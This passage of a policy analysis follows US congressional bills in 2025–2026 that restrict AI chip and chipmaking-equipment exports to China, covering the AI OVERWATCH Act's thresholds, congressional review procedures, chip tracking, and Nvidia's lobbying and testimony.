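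The administration had also pressed hard for the defense bill to include a ban on state AI laws, but Republican leaders confirmed on December 2 that it would not, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). This is weaker evidence against White House influence than it may seem, because adding a disputed provision requires agreement from both chambers and usually from the committees that handle the subject, while blocking one requires only enough resistance on one side. House Republican leaders had little reason to defy the president over the GAIN AI Act, which their chamber had never passed.

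Such resistance was easy because the talks were private and nobody had to vote against giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The private talks also left the public with little evidence of who had objected. Bloomberg's source confirmed that the act was missing, but not why. The article called this a "massive lobbying win", but that is the reporters' interpretation.

Nvidia's lobbying probably had its greatest effect through the White House. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But Sacks had his own reasons to want more American chips abroad, and the administration might have opposed the act without pressure from Nvidia.

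The House passed the negotiated defense bill on December 10. The Senate passed it on December 17, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), and Trump signed it the next day. The law has a title on AI and other emerging technologies (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026), but it does not include the GAIN AI Act.

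## Which chip bills followed in 2026, and how close are they to becoming law?

As of December 4, 2026, three bills had gotten further than the GAIN AI Act did. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and give Congress advance notice of other sales. The Chip Security Act would make exporters keep track of chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. House and Senate leaders had reportedly agreed to put all three in the defense bill for fiscal 2027, but they had not released the text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

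### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

A BIS rule put the decision into effect in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The rule required exporters to certify that their Chinese customers screened users to keep the chips from the military, and it capped shipments to China at 50% of each chip's US sales. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts the cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice the number that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Khawam also cites analysts who doubted that anyone could verify the certifications,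 since a buyer can move chips once they are in China.

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had tried to prevent such a decision. On December 4, 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 sales, they introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act. For 30 months, it would have required the Commerce Department to refuse export licenses for chips stronger than those China could already buy.

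### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act less than two weeks after the H200 decision, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported. His committee approved a revised text on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. In June he offered the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill. Mast's amendment matches Khawam's account of the January text and divides data-center chips into these groups:

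| Chips | Threshold | What BIS would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any age | TPP of 21,000 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 21 or more | Refuse every license |
| First marketed after January 1, 2026 | TPP of 4,800 or more; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Refuse every license |
| All others that BIS already controls, that meet the limits in the row above, or that have fast memory or fast links to other chips | Memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, for example | Notify Congress 30 days before approving a license |

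The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and was on sale before 2026, so BIS could still approve exports after notifying Congress. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS would have to refuse. If Nvidia halved a Blackwell chip's TPP to get under 21,000, the result would be a new chip, for which the limit is only 4,800.

The ban on new chips does not depend on memory speed, so a new chip with the H20's modest computing power and fast memory would need only the notice to Congress. Khawam's conclusion that companies could not design future chips to get around the rules is therefore slightly too strong.

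The notice would go to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, with the license application, the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. In summer the wait would be 60 days. BIS would also have to certify four things:

- The buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations.
- The sale will not reduce the supply of chips for Americans.
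- The sale will not harm the US lead in total computing power.
- The sale will not harm national security.

Taken literally, these certifications would be very hard to make. The Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely buyer, as a Chinese military company, and any large sale to China narrows the American lead in computing power. But the officials certifying a sale would work for the administration that wanted it. The GAIN AI Act had a similar weakness because it relied on the seller's word. This bill would at least give Congress the analysis behind each certification and any separate assessment by the Director of National Intelligence.

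The amendment would also cancel existing licenses for these chips. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The clause sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to resume H200 sales could shorten the freeze by writing it quickly.

BIS could not change the thresholds until 24 months after Congress received the strategy, which is probably why Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) described a ban on Blackwell sales for "at least two years". The ban has no end date, but after the 24 months BIS could raise the thresholds enough to allow Blackwell sales, if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and the change did not harm national security.

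The version in the Senate defense bill shortened the ban from 24 months to 18, according to a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted on July 15, 2026. If the bill became law in late December 2026 and the ban took effect immediately, a 24-month ban would last until the final weeks of Trump's term, while an 18-month ban would end in mid-2028 and leave his administration about seven months to loosen the limits.

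### Could Congress block a sale?

Under Mast's amendment, BIS could not issue a license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days. A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and then go to the president, who would veto it if he wanted the sale. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress would have to do all of this within the 30 days, and the president could wait ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing the resolution.

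The procedure comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed major weapons sales since 1976. By Khawam's count, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. In 2019, both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

The Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, by Banks, Warren and colleagues, keeps the 30-day wait but has no clause on joint resolutions. The omission matters little, because Congress can pass a law against a sale whether or not the act says so. The notice requirement is more useful than such a clause. For arms sales, the State Department consults the committees informally before it gives formal notice, and it generally waits if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. Neither version's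 notice clause provides for such holds, so committees could place holds on chip sales only if Commerce agreed to the same custom.

Critics also argue that the bill intrudes on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. David Sacks of the White House replied "Correct" to a social media post that called it an attack on presidential authority. Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the president controls these exports only because statutes such as ECRA let him. Congress has overruled the executive to tighten export rules before. In the defense act for fiscal 1999, it moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department because of concern about technology reaching China.

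Khawam's answer is convincing, and the blocking procedure is legally sound too. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a vote that bypasses the president, but a joint resolution goes to the president to sign or veto.

### Tracking, chipmaking machines and rented computing power

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. A version from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have given Commerce a year to require that each AI chip have location verification before export. In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a more cautious amendment that starts with a government assessment of which methods would be reliable. The version in the December deal would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper.

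One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Nvidia and other companies had objected, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. But on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing power, to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors. That weakens the objection, although tracking a customer who agrees to run the software is much easier than tracking a smuggler who tries to disable it.

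The MATCH Act covers the machines that China needs to make its own chips, mainly those from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Huawei's suppliers need such machines to expand, so the bill partly addresses the argument that chip controls only help Huawei. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. The administration would then have to impose US controls that reach foreign companies.

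The December version of the bill includes a concession to equipment makers such as ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version would have barred them from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the December version would let them do so with US permission. This would give the executive branch back some of the discretion that the bill's supporters wanted to remove.

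Chinese companies can also use advanced chips by renting computing power in other countries. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce stop this, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). That act is not one of the three in the deal, but the AI OVERWATCH Act now has its own remote-access provisions, which Republican senator Dave McCormick supports.

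BIS has meanwhile acted without new legislation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on November 19. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule applies to the chips, BIS does not have to argue that renting them out is an export. A statute would be more durable, because a later administration could withdraw the rule without asking Congress.

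### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

On July 14, 2026, Banks announced that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's defense bill. According to a report that his office reposted the next day, the manager's amendment would include all three bills despite significant opposition from the tech industry, and the administration had not publicly taken a position. China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

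Senate Democrats voted on July 14 against starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the bill that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's version.

In November, a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, gave the chip bills new momentum. Reuters reported that US authorities suspected her of spying for China, which Beijing denied. It also reported that accounts of her relationship with Jensen Huang had led both parties to demand tighter controls. Huang later testified that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her".

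The three bills had been in the Senate package since July, so the scandal cannot explain why they were under consideration. It may have mattered more in the House, where the GAIN AI Act had lacked support a year earlier. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw a "developing consensus" in Congress.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was his first signal of support. His consent mattered because his committee handles export controls.

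The claim that only Scott's approval was still needed seems to come from a single Bloomberg report. Faisal credits Bloomberg, and Al-Eqtisadiah gives the same account in Arabic. The account cites unnamed people who said that leaders of both chambers had already agreed, that the bills had changed only slightly, and that the text would appear that week. The agreement is plausible, but it has only these anonymous sources behind it, and the final wording could still differ from the versions described here.

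### Huang's testimony

Scott's committee questioned Huang later that morning. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. He said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not suspected Megaspeed. These statements are about what Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if customers did divert chips. Warren accused him of lying about the problem, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

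In his written statement, Huang took no position on the three bills but said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which had been the aim of the GAIN AI Act. Banks asked why Nvidia had lobbied against his bill if Huang agreed with it, and reminded Huang that he had called it harmful to the United States. Huang said he did not remember the remark or know the bill's details.

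### What could still stop the bills?

The White House could still press for changes before the text is final, as it did in 2025, but it has less reason to do so this time. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips or their successor, Vera Rubin, so a ban on those chips would put his stated policy into law, which is how Banks promotes the bill. The harder issue is the H200, whose export licenses Mast's amendment would cancel. But Nvidia said in November that it had stopped its licensed H200 sales to China, so canceling the licenses would cost Nvidia little in the short run.

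Nvidia still has business in China to protect, since it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October. Some of those sales could also require notice to Congress if the chips have fast memory.

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Marketplace published his estimate on December 3, before the hearing, so he may not have known of Scott's endorsement. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign the defense bill almost regardless of its contents because he wants the military spending. Trump did veto the fiscal 2021 defense bill, but Congress overrode him within ten days.
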